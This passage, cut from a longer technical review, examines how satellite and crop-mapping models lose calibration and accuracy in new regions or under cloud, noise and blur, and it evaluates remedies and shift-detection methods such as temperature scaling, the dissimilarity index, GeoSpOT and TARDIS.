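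Here L is the training loss and y_i are the N training labels. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data. If 40% of the training fields grow maize, 35% soybeans and 25% wheat, a model whose output has drifted all the way to f* predicts maize with a confidence of 0.40.

The drift appeared on eight datasets of images and text, with three training losses, in convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell test examples from training examples. The more easily the classifier separated them, the closer the main model's outputs tended to be to the constant.

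Kang and colleagues explain why a network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs move toward a constant. Each layer calculates Wφ + b from the features φ it receives. Training shapes the weights W to respond to the directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so Wφ is smaller, and it shrinks further with each layer. The output then depends mainly on b, which is the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the output produced by these constants alone was close to each class's share of the training data.

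The two results are compatible, because confidence depends on how strong a signal reaches the last layer. Multiplying an input's values by ever larger numbers eventually makes that signal strong, whatever the input shows. Unfamiliar patterns tend to produce a weak signal when the input's values are in the normal range. Images from a new region have normal pixel values, so the drift that Kang and colleagues describe is the better guide where the landscape really looks different. The Prithvi crop model partly fits this, since its confidence fell in the off-season, though far too little.

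Another reason not to rely on the drift is that the constant prediction has low confidence only if the training classes are fairly balanced. Wheat made up about 83% of the Indian fields in the AlphaEarth crop comparison, so a classifier trained on those fields in their natural proportions would drift towards predicting wheat with a confidence of about 0.83. The eight datasets also contained no satellite images, and the researchers can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

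### Features that no longer go with the label

One exception Kang and colleagues report suggests a more worrying mechanism. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. When they added speckled noise to the photographs, the signal inside the network grew stronger instead of weaker, and the predicted ages went up. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

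Texture would then be a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Crop mapping has many possible shortcuts, including field shape. In a hypothetical source region, 200 fields are circular because of how farmers irrigate them, and 180 of those grow maize. A model that has learned this pattern gives circular fields a 0.90 probability of maize, which is well calibrated for that region. In the target region, farmers use the same equipment mainly for alfalfa, and only 60 of 200 circular fields grow maize. The model still gives circular fields a 0.90 probability of maize, but its maize predictions for them are right only 30% of the time.

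The circles look the same in both regions, so the input resembles the training data and its signal is just as strong. Even a perfect detector of unusual images wouldn't flag it. An ensemble wouldn't help much either, because models trained on the source data would probably all learn the same relation and agree with each other.

Shortcuts seem a more likely cause of confident errors between regions than extreme inputs, because a difference in farming or building customs is enough to make them fail. The biomass model that recognised locations in central Africa shows how readily models learn shortcuts. It is unknown whether shortcuts explain the overconfidence at Giurgiu. A test would need to change one feature at a time, such as the shape of the fields, and measure how the model's confidence changes.

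### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues have made the most thorough measurements of calibration under shift for satellite models. They compared 16 encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on everyday photographs, and one untrained encoder that applies random filters. They froze every encoder and trained only a small final part on each of nine datasets. For the four classification datasets, where each whole image belongs to one of 10 to 45 classes, this part was a single linear layer. For the other five, it was a small decoder that labelled every pixel.

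The models were trained on clean images, then tested on images with artificial defects at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about a fifth of the image at level 1 and all of it at level 5. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur smeared each pixel over 3 to 21 neighbours. The pixel-labelling tests excluded cloud, partly because one of those datasets has cloud as its label.

On clean images, the two kinds of pretraining gave nearly the same average accuracy, 0.847 for the satellite encoders and 0.839 for the others. Their calibration was also equally good on these images, but it did not remain equal. The table gives averages over the four classification datasets.

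| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, everyday-photo encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

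Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the defects grew worse. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) likewise found that several models that label each pixel were overconfident in the cloudy parts of images.

Confidence did fall, though. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so the published figures bound average confidence. Across all 16 encoders, average confidence was at least 0.80 on clean images and at most about 0.69 at cloud severity 3. It therefore fell by 0.1 or more while accuracy fell by 0.5, which again suggests that confidence falls far too slowly as accuracy drops.

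Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoder rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of encoder pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for expected calibration error (ECE), so the two ECE rankings were almost unrelated. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, had the worst ECE on clean images (0.064) and the best at cloud severity 3 (0.09). The ECE of TerraMind, a satellite encoder, rose from 0.027 to 0.51.

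The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the others at every severity of every defect. The gap remained on the two datasets where every encoder received only red, green and blue, so different input bands did not cause it. On those datasets, average ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. The satellite encoders' ECE also rose more in the pixel-labelling tests, where the strongest blur multiplied it by 4.8, compared with 3.5 for the others, although both groups lost similar amounts of accuracy.

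### Do satellite embeddings change too little?

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' embeddings change too little when an image is damaged. If a damaged image gets nearly the same embedding as a clean one, the final layer will produce nearly the same confidence.

They measured rigidity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged in the embedding before and after damage. If X and Y hold the clean and damaged embeddings, with the average of each column subtracted, then

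CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall size. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the everyday-photo encoders 0.61.

Two further measurements support this. The everyday-photo encoders tended to be less confident on images whose embeddings moved further (correlation −0.17), while the satellite encoders showed hardly any such tendency (−0.07). For the satellite encoders, about 14% of test images had both an embedding that moved more than the median and a wrong prediction made with confidence above 0.9. The share was about 6% for the everyday-photo encoders, a ratio of about 2.4 before rounding.

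This evidence is correlational and comes from a small number of encoders. In all 15 combinations of defect and severity, more rigid encoders tended to have larger increases in ECE, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. The same encoders appear in all 15, so the results are not independent. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, is a clear exception to the pattern. Its CKA was 0.79, but it made confident errors of this kind on only 3% of its test images, the lowest share of any encoder.

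CKA can also miss large movements in the embeddings. Because it subtracts the averages first, it stays at 1 if cloud shifts every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Such a shift could push most images across a boundary into one class, so that the model assigns them to that class with high confidence. The overconfidence would then come from the common shift rather than from rigidity.

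As the researchers acknowledge, the two groups of encoders differ in more than their pretraining images. They also differ in architecture and size. Training on everyday photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies, so those encoders may already have been trained on images with similar defects. The encoder with random filters had a worse ECE under cloud than any of the pretrained ones, so the problem can occur without satellite pretraining. Isolating the effect of satellite pretraining would require training encoders that differ only in their pretraining images.

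### Three attempts to repair the confidence

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence is 0.98. Dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy doesn't either. The developer chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of some held-out examples. Lehmann and colleagues chose T using 400 clean images per dataset, because a real user would have no labelled images of the conditions the model will face later.

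Under cloud of severity 3, temperature scaling left the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the satellite encoders at 0.40 and raised that of the other encoders from 0.24 to 0.25. In the calibration example at the start of this report, the model's confidences are the same in both regions, but it is overconfident by 7 points in the home region and 35 in the target region. A correction that removes the 7 points at home therefore leaves the model 28 points overconfident in the target region.

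Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse, as it did for Swin-Tiny, where it increased ECE at cloud severity 3 by 0.069. This suggests that the model was underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence everywhere. Its excellent calibration under cloud before scaling may have been partly luck, because an underconfident model can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident.

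The deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of five final layers, trained from different random starting values on the same frozen encoder, so all five shared that encoder's errors. At cloud severity 3, the ensemble reduced ECE for 11 of 15 encoders, but the average reduction was only about 0.02, from an average of about 0.33.

Ensembles of complete models might do better. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of five separately trained networks. Even without a change of region, the common uncertainty measures were poor at identifying individual wrong pixels, though considerably better at identifying whole images that the model had labelled badly. Rey and colleagues also trained on one dataset of French crops and another of forests worldwide. They recommend testing uncertainty separately for each use because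 the results varied between datasets and architectures.

The third remedy replaced the final linear layer with a Gaussian process, which averages the predictions of many functions that fit the training data instead of relying on one set of weights. Where the training data don't determine the answer, those functions disagree, so the average is less confident. The change roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, a larger reduction than either of the other methods achieved.

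On clean images, however, the method tripled ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108. Part of the gain under cloud may therefore come from lower confidence on all images, which a developer could get more easily by choosing a large T. The method was also hard to train, and the researchers had to simplify their first version because it gave unstable results for several encoders.

All three remedies started from frozen encoders, so these experiments don't show whether fine-tuning the whole network would have improved its calibration under shift.

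### Simulated defects are not new regions

The main objection to applying these results to a new region is that all the shifts were artificial. Cloud, noise and blur remove information from an image without changing which label is correct. They can't reproduce cases where circular fields grow a different crop in another country, or where a rare class becomes common in a new region.

An older study by Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial image corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, such as photographs collected in a new way. The study tested 204 classifiers of everyday photographs in 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption and seven natural shifts. Among these classifiers, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image were unusually stable between neighbouring frames of a video, but on one of the two video datasets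 they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable ordinary models. The experiments measured accuracy, so calibration could behave differently, but that would need its own evidence.

Even simulations of the same defect can give different results. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of artificial defect to high-resolution aerial and satellite images. Motion blur was among the most harmful in its scene classification test, reducing the accuracy of one version of RemoteCLIP from 95% to 74%, while cloud reduced it by less than two points. In the experiments of Lehmann and colleagues, blur was the mildest of the three defects. Severity levels are also not standardized, so "severity 3" in one study may not match "severity 3" in another.

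Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the pretraining task may matter more than the source of the images, so satellite pretraining as such may not be to blame. In scene classification, models that learned mainly by reconstructing hidden parts of satellite images lost 12 to 29 points of accuracy on average, while models that learned by matching satellite images to captions lost only 5 to 8. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, not confidence. Most of the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested learned by reconstruction.

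The severity of the artificial defects matters too. Models did around 20% worse on the real shifts in EarthShift, which is about how much the 16 encoders' performance dropped under blur of severity 3. At that level of blur, average ECE was 0.17 for the satellite encoders and 0.07 for the others. The satellite encoders' calibration error is serious, but much smaller than under cloud. These are probably the fairest published figures to use for a typical change of region.

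### Calibration measured in real regions

Direct measurements are scarce. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, examined 137 studies that mapped or predicted floods, fires, droughts and other hazards. The main test held out a region in 25 of them. Only 16 of the 137 estimated uncertainty, and only two reported explicitly calibrated probabilities. EarthShift has the real shifts that Lehmann and colleagues lacked, but it reports only accuracy. Its datasets have labels on both sides of each shift, so measuring calibration as well would be an obvious next experiment.

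The in-season tests of the Prithvi crop model are among the few that report calibration across regions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.076 at the four foreign sites and 0.044 at the four American ones, and it was reasonably calibrated at every foreign site except Giurgiu. A smaller version of the same encoder did much worse under simulated cloud, with an ECE of 0.59 at severity 3, the worst of the 15 pretrained encoders. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

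Some published figures can be mistaken for measures of calibration across regions. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 8.1% against independent labels, but those labels come from the area the map was made for, so the figure does not test transfer. The study also defines confidence as one minus normalised entropy, which is not a probability of being right. When a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, that formula gives a confidence of 0.53. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 90% of such pixels, yet it would appear underconfident by 37 percentage points.

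*The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) describes a separate model trained to estimate whether the fields drawn in each map cell are real. It was tested on one country at a time, with that country left out of training. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a cell with real fields gets a higher score than a cell without. AUC averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.95 in Slovakia to 0.64 in Brazil. Guessing would give 0.50. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every score were halved. Even the Slovak result therefore doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the fields are real.

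*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps, recommends reporting calibration separately for each region or land cover class. A user could then see a case like Giurgiu, which an average over all sites would hide. The guidelines also advise running the model on a few map tiles from ecologically different regions before producing the whole map, and comparing the results with any reference data available there. They add that no such check can guarantee calibration in places without reference data.

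## Measuring how far a new region is from the training data

A user can compare satellite images of a target region with the training data long before anyone has labels for them. If the two differ greatly, the model has to extrapolate, and its scores from the source region are a poor guide to its accuracy in the target region. Geographic distance doesn't measure this difference well, as the failures within the American Corn Belt show, so researchers measure the distance between the inputs themselves.

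### The area of applicability

In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed a test that a user can apply to every pixel of a map. It checks whether the pixel is in the model's area of applicability, which they define as the places similar enough to the training data that the model's cross-validation error should still hold.

The developer first subtracts each input variable's training average and divides by its training standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of temperature become comparable. The developer then multiplies each variable by its importance in the model. For a random forest, importance is how much shuffling the variable's values increases the model's error. Without this weighting, a pixel could look far from the training data because of a variable that the model hardly uses.

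The dissimilarity index (DI) of a new pixel k is

DI_k = d_k / d̄

where d_k is the distance from the pixel to the nearest training point in the weighted variables, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. A DI of 0 means that the training data contain an identical point. Above 1, the pixel is further from its nearest training point than two training points are from each other on average.

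Using the nearest training point makes the index sensitive to gaps within the training data. If the training data come from hot, dry places and cold, wet ones, a hot, wet pixel lies within the range of both temperature and rainfall, so a check of minimums and maximums would pass it. Its DI would still be high, because no training point is both hot and wet.

To set a maximum DI, the developer also calculates the DI of every training point, using the distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. The threshold is the upper quartile of these values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the lower and upper quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. If the average distance between training points is 2.0, a pixel 0.9 from its nearest training point has a DI of 0.45 and falls outside the area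 of applicability. A pixel 0.5 away has a DI of 0.25 and falls inside.

The CAST package also caps the threshold at the largest DI among the training points (*R/trainDI.R*; Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, 2024). If that were 0.32 in the example, the threshold would be 0.32.

### How the folds change the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how the developer chose the folds. Suppose the training fields lie in tight clusters, and the quartiles of 0.10 and 0.20 came from folds that kept each cluster whole. With random folds, most fields would have a close neighbour in another fold, so the distances would shrink. The quartiles might then be 0.02 and 0.04, giving a threshold of 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.07. The pixel with a DI of 0.25 would also exceed the threshold.

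Meyer and Pebesma demonstrated this with 500 simulated training points in 50 clusters across Europe and a target variable that ranged from 0 to 1. Cross-validation with random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.046. Each estimate was roughly right for its area. A developer who reported the random-fold error with the larger area would have understated the true error by more than half.

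The area of applicability is where the model should do about as well as it did in cross-validation, which may still be poorly. In the African maize study, holding out whole countries would probably raise the threshold and enlarge the area, but the expected R² inside it would be below zero.

### How well the index finds errors

In their main test, Meyer and Pebesma used 972 simulated prediction tasks across Europe, for which they knew the correct value everywhere. For each task they trained a random forest on 25 to 100 randomly placed points, using 19 climate variables. The true error agreed on average with the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

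In one of these tasks, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The error over the whole map was only 0.10, which implies that the outside area covered just 2–4% of the map. The whole-map figure alone would not have revealed the high error there. The highest DI values were in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway, where the climate differs most from that of the training points.

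The DI also matched the true errors much better than the usual uncertainty measure for a random forest, which is the spread of its individual trees' predictions. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree returns the same value however far away the input is, so the spread stops growing where users most need a warning.

These simulations favour the method because the simulated values depended clearly on climate, so unfamiliar conditions were almost the only source of error. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the DI will track errors less closely where the inputs explain the outcome poorly, as they usually do for crop yields. Even in the simulations, the DI was much better at identifying the places with the largest errors than at ranking the rest. Their DI-based estimates of the error at each place inside the area explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in the true error.

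The index uses only the nearest training point, so a pixel with one similar field in the training data can score as well as a pixel with a hundred. Schumacher (2024) supplements it with local point density, the number of training points similar enough to put the pixel inside the area. A user can then be more suspicious of a pixel that qualifies because of a single, possibly unusual, field.

The method also suits a random forest with a dozen variables better than a network such as Prithvi. The CAST software weights all variables equally when it has no importance scores, and networks don't usually come with them. A developer could measure distances between embeddings instead, as chemists have tried with neural networks, but Meyer and Pebesma tested only random forests.

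### Comparing whole regions with GeoSpOT

A ministry deciding which country's model to borrow needs to compare whole regions rather than single pixels. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a distance for this purpose, GeoSpOT, based on optimal transport. Optimal transport matches the points in two datasets so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible.

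Suppose a source region has two fields with greenness values of 0.3 and 0.5, and a target region has two with 0.4 and 0.8. Matching 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.5 with 0.8 costs 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.2 per field. Matching 0.3 with 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.4 costs 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.3 per field. The optimal transport distance is the lower of the two, 0.2. (The quantity W that kNNDM uses to choose folds is the same thing, applied to distances in kilometres.)

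In place of the difference in greenness, GeoSpOT uses a cost that mixes what an image shows with where it comes from:

cost = λ × d_features^p + (1 − λ) × d_location^p

Here d_features is one minus the cosine of the angle between two image embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance between the two places, d_location, can be the distance on the globe or the same cosine formula applied to location embeddings. The exponent p is fixed, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two distances. With p = 1 and λ = 0.5, two images with a feature distance of 0.2 and a location distance of 0.6 have a combined distance of 0.4.

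Location embeddings come from networks that take only a latitude and longitude. GeoCLIP was trained to match coordinates with Flickr photographs, and SatCLIP to match them with satellite images. Places that look alike should therefore get similar embeddings even if they are far apart. When λ = 0, a user can calculate GeoSpOT from coordinates alone, before downloading any images of the target region.

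Zhang and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts the relative change in accuracy:

Δ = (A_source − A_target) / A_target × 100%

Both accuracies are measured in the target region. A_source is the accuracy of a model trained in the source region, and A_target is that of a model trained in the target region. If they are 45% and 60%, Δ is −25%. If the target region would be hard for any model, comparing with a locally trained one removes much of that effect.

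They trained a model for each country and tested it in the others. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and loss, which is 1 if pairs of countries have the same order by distance as by loss, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Basis of the distance | Geo-YFCC images | Geo-YFCC captions | FMoW | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text embeddings | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
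| GeoCLIP location embeddings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both of these, λ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| SatCLIP location embeddings | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Geo-YFCC contains Flickr photographs and their captions from 62 countries, and GeoDE contains photographs of 40 common object types. Only FMoW, the dataset of land and building uses from which FMoW-WILDS was made, contains satellite images. The highest correlation on FMoW, 0.65, came from GeoCLIP alone, so coordinates predicted the loss better than the satellite images did. The image embeddings came from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and an encoder made for satellite data might have done better.

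Distance on the globe did worse than GeoCLIP on every dataset, though it slightly outperformed text embeddings on the captions. Part of the reason may be that, for each pair of countries, Zhang and colleagues divided all distances between points by the largest distance in that pair. Two countries whose points lie 900 to 1,000 km apart can therefore get much the same score as two whose points lie 9,000 to 10,000 km apart, so the score loses most of the information about how far apart the countries are.

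A correlation of 0.65 is useful for ranking countries, but not for predicting the accuracy in any one of them. The best version of the distance explained 56% of the variation in Δ on the Geo-YFCC images, 41% on FMoW and 19% on GeoDE. The 25 countries in FMoW form 600 ordered pairs, but each country appears in 48 of them, so they provide less evidence than 600 independent pairs would. The best λ also varied between datasets, and a user has to measure some losses to find it.

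### Choosing which countries to train on

GeoSpOT can also help a developer choose training data for a target without labels. The procedure starts with the country closest to the target, then repeatedly adds whichever country brings the combined data closest to the target, until it has the number of countries the developer wants. Two countries that each resemble a different half of the target can be a better choice than the two that are individually closest. For Brazil, the selection based on GeoCLIP included Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

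Zhang and colleagues tried this on the Flickr photographs, with Brazil, China and the United States as targets and a limit of 2,000 training images. Choosing one, two or five countries by any version of the distance gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. The best selections also gave higher accuracy than spreading the same number of images across all the other countries, though not for every target and number of countries.

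It is hard to know how many countries to choose. Going from one to five helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States, whose closest country by every measure was Canada. A user could not have predicted these results from the distances. The published selection experiments used only Flickr photographs and captions, so we don't yet know whether the procedure works for choosing crop data.

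### The same distance in both directions

GeoSpOT gives the same distance from Ohio to Nebraska as from Nebraska to Ohio, so it predicts the same loss for both. But in the Corn Belt study, transfer often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, found a similar asymmetry in commuting models. They trained a separate model on each of 48 American states and tested it on counties in the other states. For some pairs of states, the overlap between predicted and real flows (CPC) differed by up to 0.2 depending on which state supplied the training data.

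They also measured how much each input variable reveals about whether a place belongs to the source or the target, and averaged this over 133 variables. Predictions tended to be less accurate when this average was larger, for all four kinds of model. The association was much weaker for DeepGravity, the most accurate of the four, with a coefficient of −0.02, compared with −0.21 to −0.43 for the others. All four used the same inputs, so the effect of a given distance seems to depend on the model too.

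Unlike GeoSpOT, the dissimilarity index can change when the training and target regions are swapped. Suppose greenness runs from 0.2 to 0.8 in one region and from 0.4 to 0.6 in another. Every field in the second region has a close match in the first, so the index is low when a model trained in the first region is applied to the second. If the model is trained in the second region instead, many fields in the first have no close match, and the index is higher for those fields. An index of this kind is therefore preferable when the training region may cover a narrower range of conditions than the target.

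### Training a detector on the model's activations

Both of these methods leave open whether the model itself treats the new images differently. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, developed a method called TARDIS that looks inside the network. It uses activations, the values that the network's internal units produce for an image. A detector can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their activations, but it needs labelled examples of both, and a user with a new set of images doesn't know which are which. TARDIS creates substitute labels as follows:

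1. Collect some of the model's training images and some images from the places where someone wants to use it.
2. Run the model on all of them without changing it, and record the activations from one layer as a list of numbers for each image.
3. Sort the lists into clusters of similar ones, ignoring where the images came from.
4. Label all the new images in a cluster familiar if training images make up at least a set share of it, and unfamiliar otherwise.
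5. Train a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations.

If the minimum share is 10%, a cluster of 20 images counts as familiar when three of them are training images (15%) and unfamiliar when only one is (5%). Once trained, the detector can estimate the probability that any other image is unfamiliar.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on EuroSAT, a set of European satellite images in ten land-cover classes, and xBD, a set of high-resolution images of places hit by disasters. They knew which images were from elsewhere, so they could compare TARDIS with a detector trained on the true labels. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores an image from the new setting higher than one from the old.

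| Training images | New images | AUC, substitute labels | AUC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Flood in Nepal | Flood in the American Midwest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wildfire in Santa Rosa | Woolsey wildfire | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Flood in Nepal | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Earthquake in Mexico | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The substitute labels worked nearly as well as the true ones. In each of another ten tests, the researchers removed one EuroSAT class from training and checked whether the detector flagged its images as unlike the training data. AUC ranged from 1.00 for seas and lakes to 0.56 for highways, which is little better than guessing. Highway images also show the fields or houses beside the road, which may be why the detector distinguished them so poorly from the training images.

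Ekim and colleagues write that TARDIS matches the best existing detectors. They report an average AUC of 0.95 for the removed classes, but their ten individual results average 0.88. If the other methods' averages are correct, TARDIS is slightly behind plain softmax confidence, which averages 0.90. For the changes of place, time and disaster, they report an average of 0.98, but the individual results average 0.95, still above the 0.92 for softmax confidence.

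A high AUC shows that the detector can distinguish two regions, but not that the model fails in one of them. The biomass variables from central Africa also revealed a forest's location, so it isn't surprising that a network's activations separate Western from Eastern Europe. A detector that flagged everything east of Vienna would do well on this test even if the model were equally accurate in both regions.

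The researchers also applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 500 of its training images and 1,200 images from random places on land around the world. The detector tended to flag deserts and polar regions. The researchers found one link to accuracy, which was that the detector less clearly classed images as familiar in countries where the field model did poorly, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. This pattern comes from a couple of dozen countries that all supplied training data, so it is only weak evidence about countries outside the training data.

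TARDIS takes little compute to run. Ekim and colleagues calculate that one graphics processor could screen mainland Africa in under four hours. That time covers the final classifier but not the earlier step of running the field model far enough to get the activations. The user also needs some of the original training images, which the model's developers may not have released.

### Why these checks cannot detect concept shift

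All three methods share a limit that better networks or more images can't remove, because they use only the model, its training data and the inputs from the target region. Two target regions can have the same P(x), so that every input is equally common in both, but a different P(y|x), so that the correct answers differ. The model then makes the same predictions in both regions, but its accuracy differs. Any check limited to this information returns the same result for both regions, apart from chance differences between samples, so it must be wrong about the model's accuracy in at least one of them.

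Suppose a model was trained on data from a region where maize fields with an NDVI of 0.5 yield two tonnes per hectare and fields with an NDVI of 0.7 yield three. Two target regions have the same mix of NDVI values. In region A, farmers use the same seed and fertiliser as in the training region. In region B, the maize grows as many leaves but half as much grain.

| | Source | Region A | Region B |
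|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with NDVI 0.5 / 0.7 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Dissimilarity index of every field | – | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal transport distance in NDVI | – | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted average yield (tonnes per hectare) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Measured average yield (tonnes per hectare) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Suppose regions A and B give the model identical inputs, but it predicts the harvest correctly in A and predicts twice the real harvest in B. Both regions are the same distance from the training data, so distance can't reveal the error in B. A TARDIS detector would also miss it, because identical inputs produce identical activations. Confidence, entropy and disagreement within an ensemble have the same limitation, because they depend on the same inputs.

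GeoSpOT can include location, which differs between regions A and B, but location is just another input. If the farmers in region A switch next year to a variety that looks the same from above but yields half as much, the coordinates, the greenness and every distance will stay the same, but the model will be wrong by a factor of two.

Regions with different farming often look different as well, which may be part of the reason GeoSpOT works. The losses that Zhang and colleagues predicted came from every kind of shift together, including concept shift, and they still correlated with distance. Distance can therefore be useful evidence about concept shift on average, but it can't show whether a particular region is an exception. Zhou and colleagues claim to measure only covariate shift, because the labels in the target region are unknown.

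A developer can sometimes make the hidden difference visible by adding its cause to the model's inputs. If region B gets half the grain because its farmers use less fertiliser, and the developer has fertiliser records for every region, adding them turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. The fields in region B would then have a high DI. This works only if someone has guessed the cause, recorded it and retrained the model with the new variable. Meyer and Pebesma warn that factors missing from the model are also missing from its area of applicability, which they call a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

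### Unfamiliar regions where the model works

The opposite error is a false alarm, where the inputs look strange but the model is right. The desert images that TARDIS flagged are a likely example. The Sahara looks nothing like the farmland the field model was trained on, but most of it has no fields, so the model is right if it finds none there. Ekim and colleagues had no field labels for these random images, so they couldn't check how often this happened.

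A distance measure gives false alarms because it counts differences that don't affect the model's predictions. If the soil in a new region is darker but the crops ripen in the same order, a model that relies on the timing of growth will still work. Weighting each variable by its importance to the model partly helps. In Meyer and Pebesma's detailed simulation, it raised the correlation between the dissimilarity index (DI) and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71.

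The scale of a variable can also change whether a new place is flagged as too far from the training data, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the training data come from places with 100 mm and 1,000 mm of rain a year, and the new places have 50 mm and 1,500 mm. In millimetres, the wetter place is further from its nearest training point, at 500 mm compared with 50 mm. On a logarithmic scale, the drier place is further away, because it has half the rain of its nearest match while the wetter place has one and a half times as much. A random forest makes the same predictions on either scale, because its splits depend only on whether a value lies above or below a cut-off, but its area of applicability could be quite different.

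Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only inside the area of applicability. This is sensible for a published map, whose readers may not know where the model extrapolated. Someone who can still collect labels in the target region has less reason to discard predictions outside that area, because a few labels there would show whether the predictions are accurate. It is also useful to label some places inside the area, because concept shift there would otherwise go unnoticed.

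## Using the model's own uncertainty to estimate accuracy and withhold predictions

Distance measures show how unfamiliar a region looks, but a ministry deciding whether to publish a crop map wants an accuracy figure, and someone already using the map wants to know which fields to leave blank. The model's predictions on unlabelled images of the target region can help with both. Estimating accuracy requires the model's average confidence to match its actual accuracy, while withholding the worst predictions only requires wrong predictions to have lower confidence than correct ones. Halving every confidence score would therefore ruin the accuracy estimate without changing which fields have the lowest confidence.

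### Subtracting the fall in confidence

If a model were calibrated in the target region, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident, so Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the change in confidence instead. Their difference of confidences (DoC) gives

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

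where both confidences are averages. The formula tolerates overconfidence as long as it is the same in both places. Its error is exactly the amount by which overconfidence grows between them.

The matched in-season and off-season runs of the Prithvi crop model show how large that error can be. At Urbana, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.761 − (0.779 − 0.565) = 0.547, but the true accuracy was 0.102. The whole error of 0.445 comes from the rise in overconfidence from 0.018 to 0.463.

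| Site | Estimated off-season accuracy | True accuracy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.547 | 0.102 | 0.445 |
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.758 | 0.359 | 0.399 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.424 | 0.187 | 0.237 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
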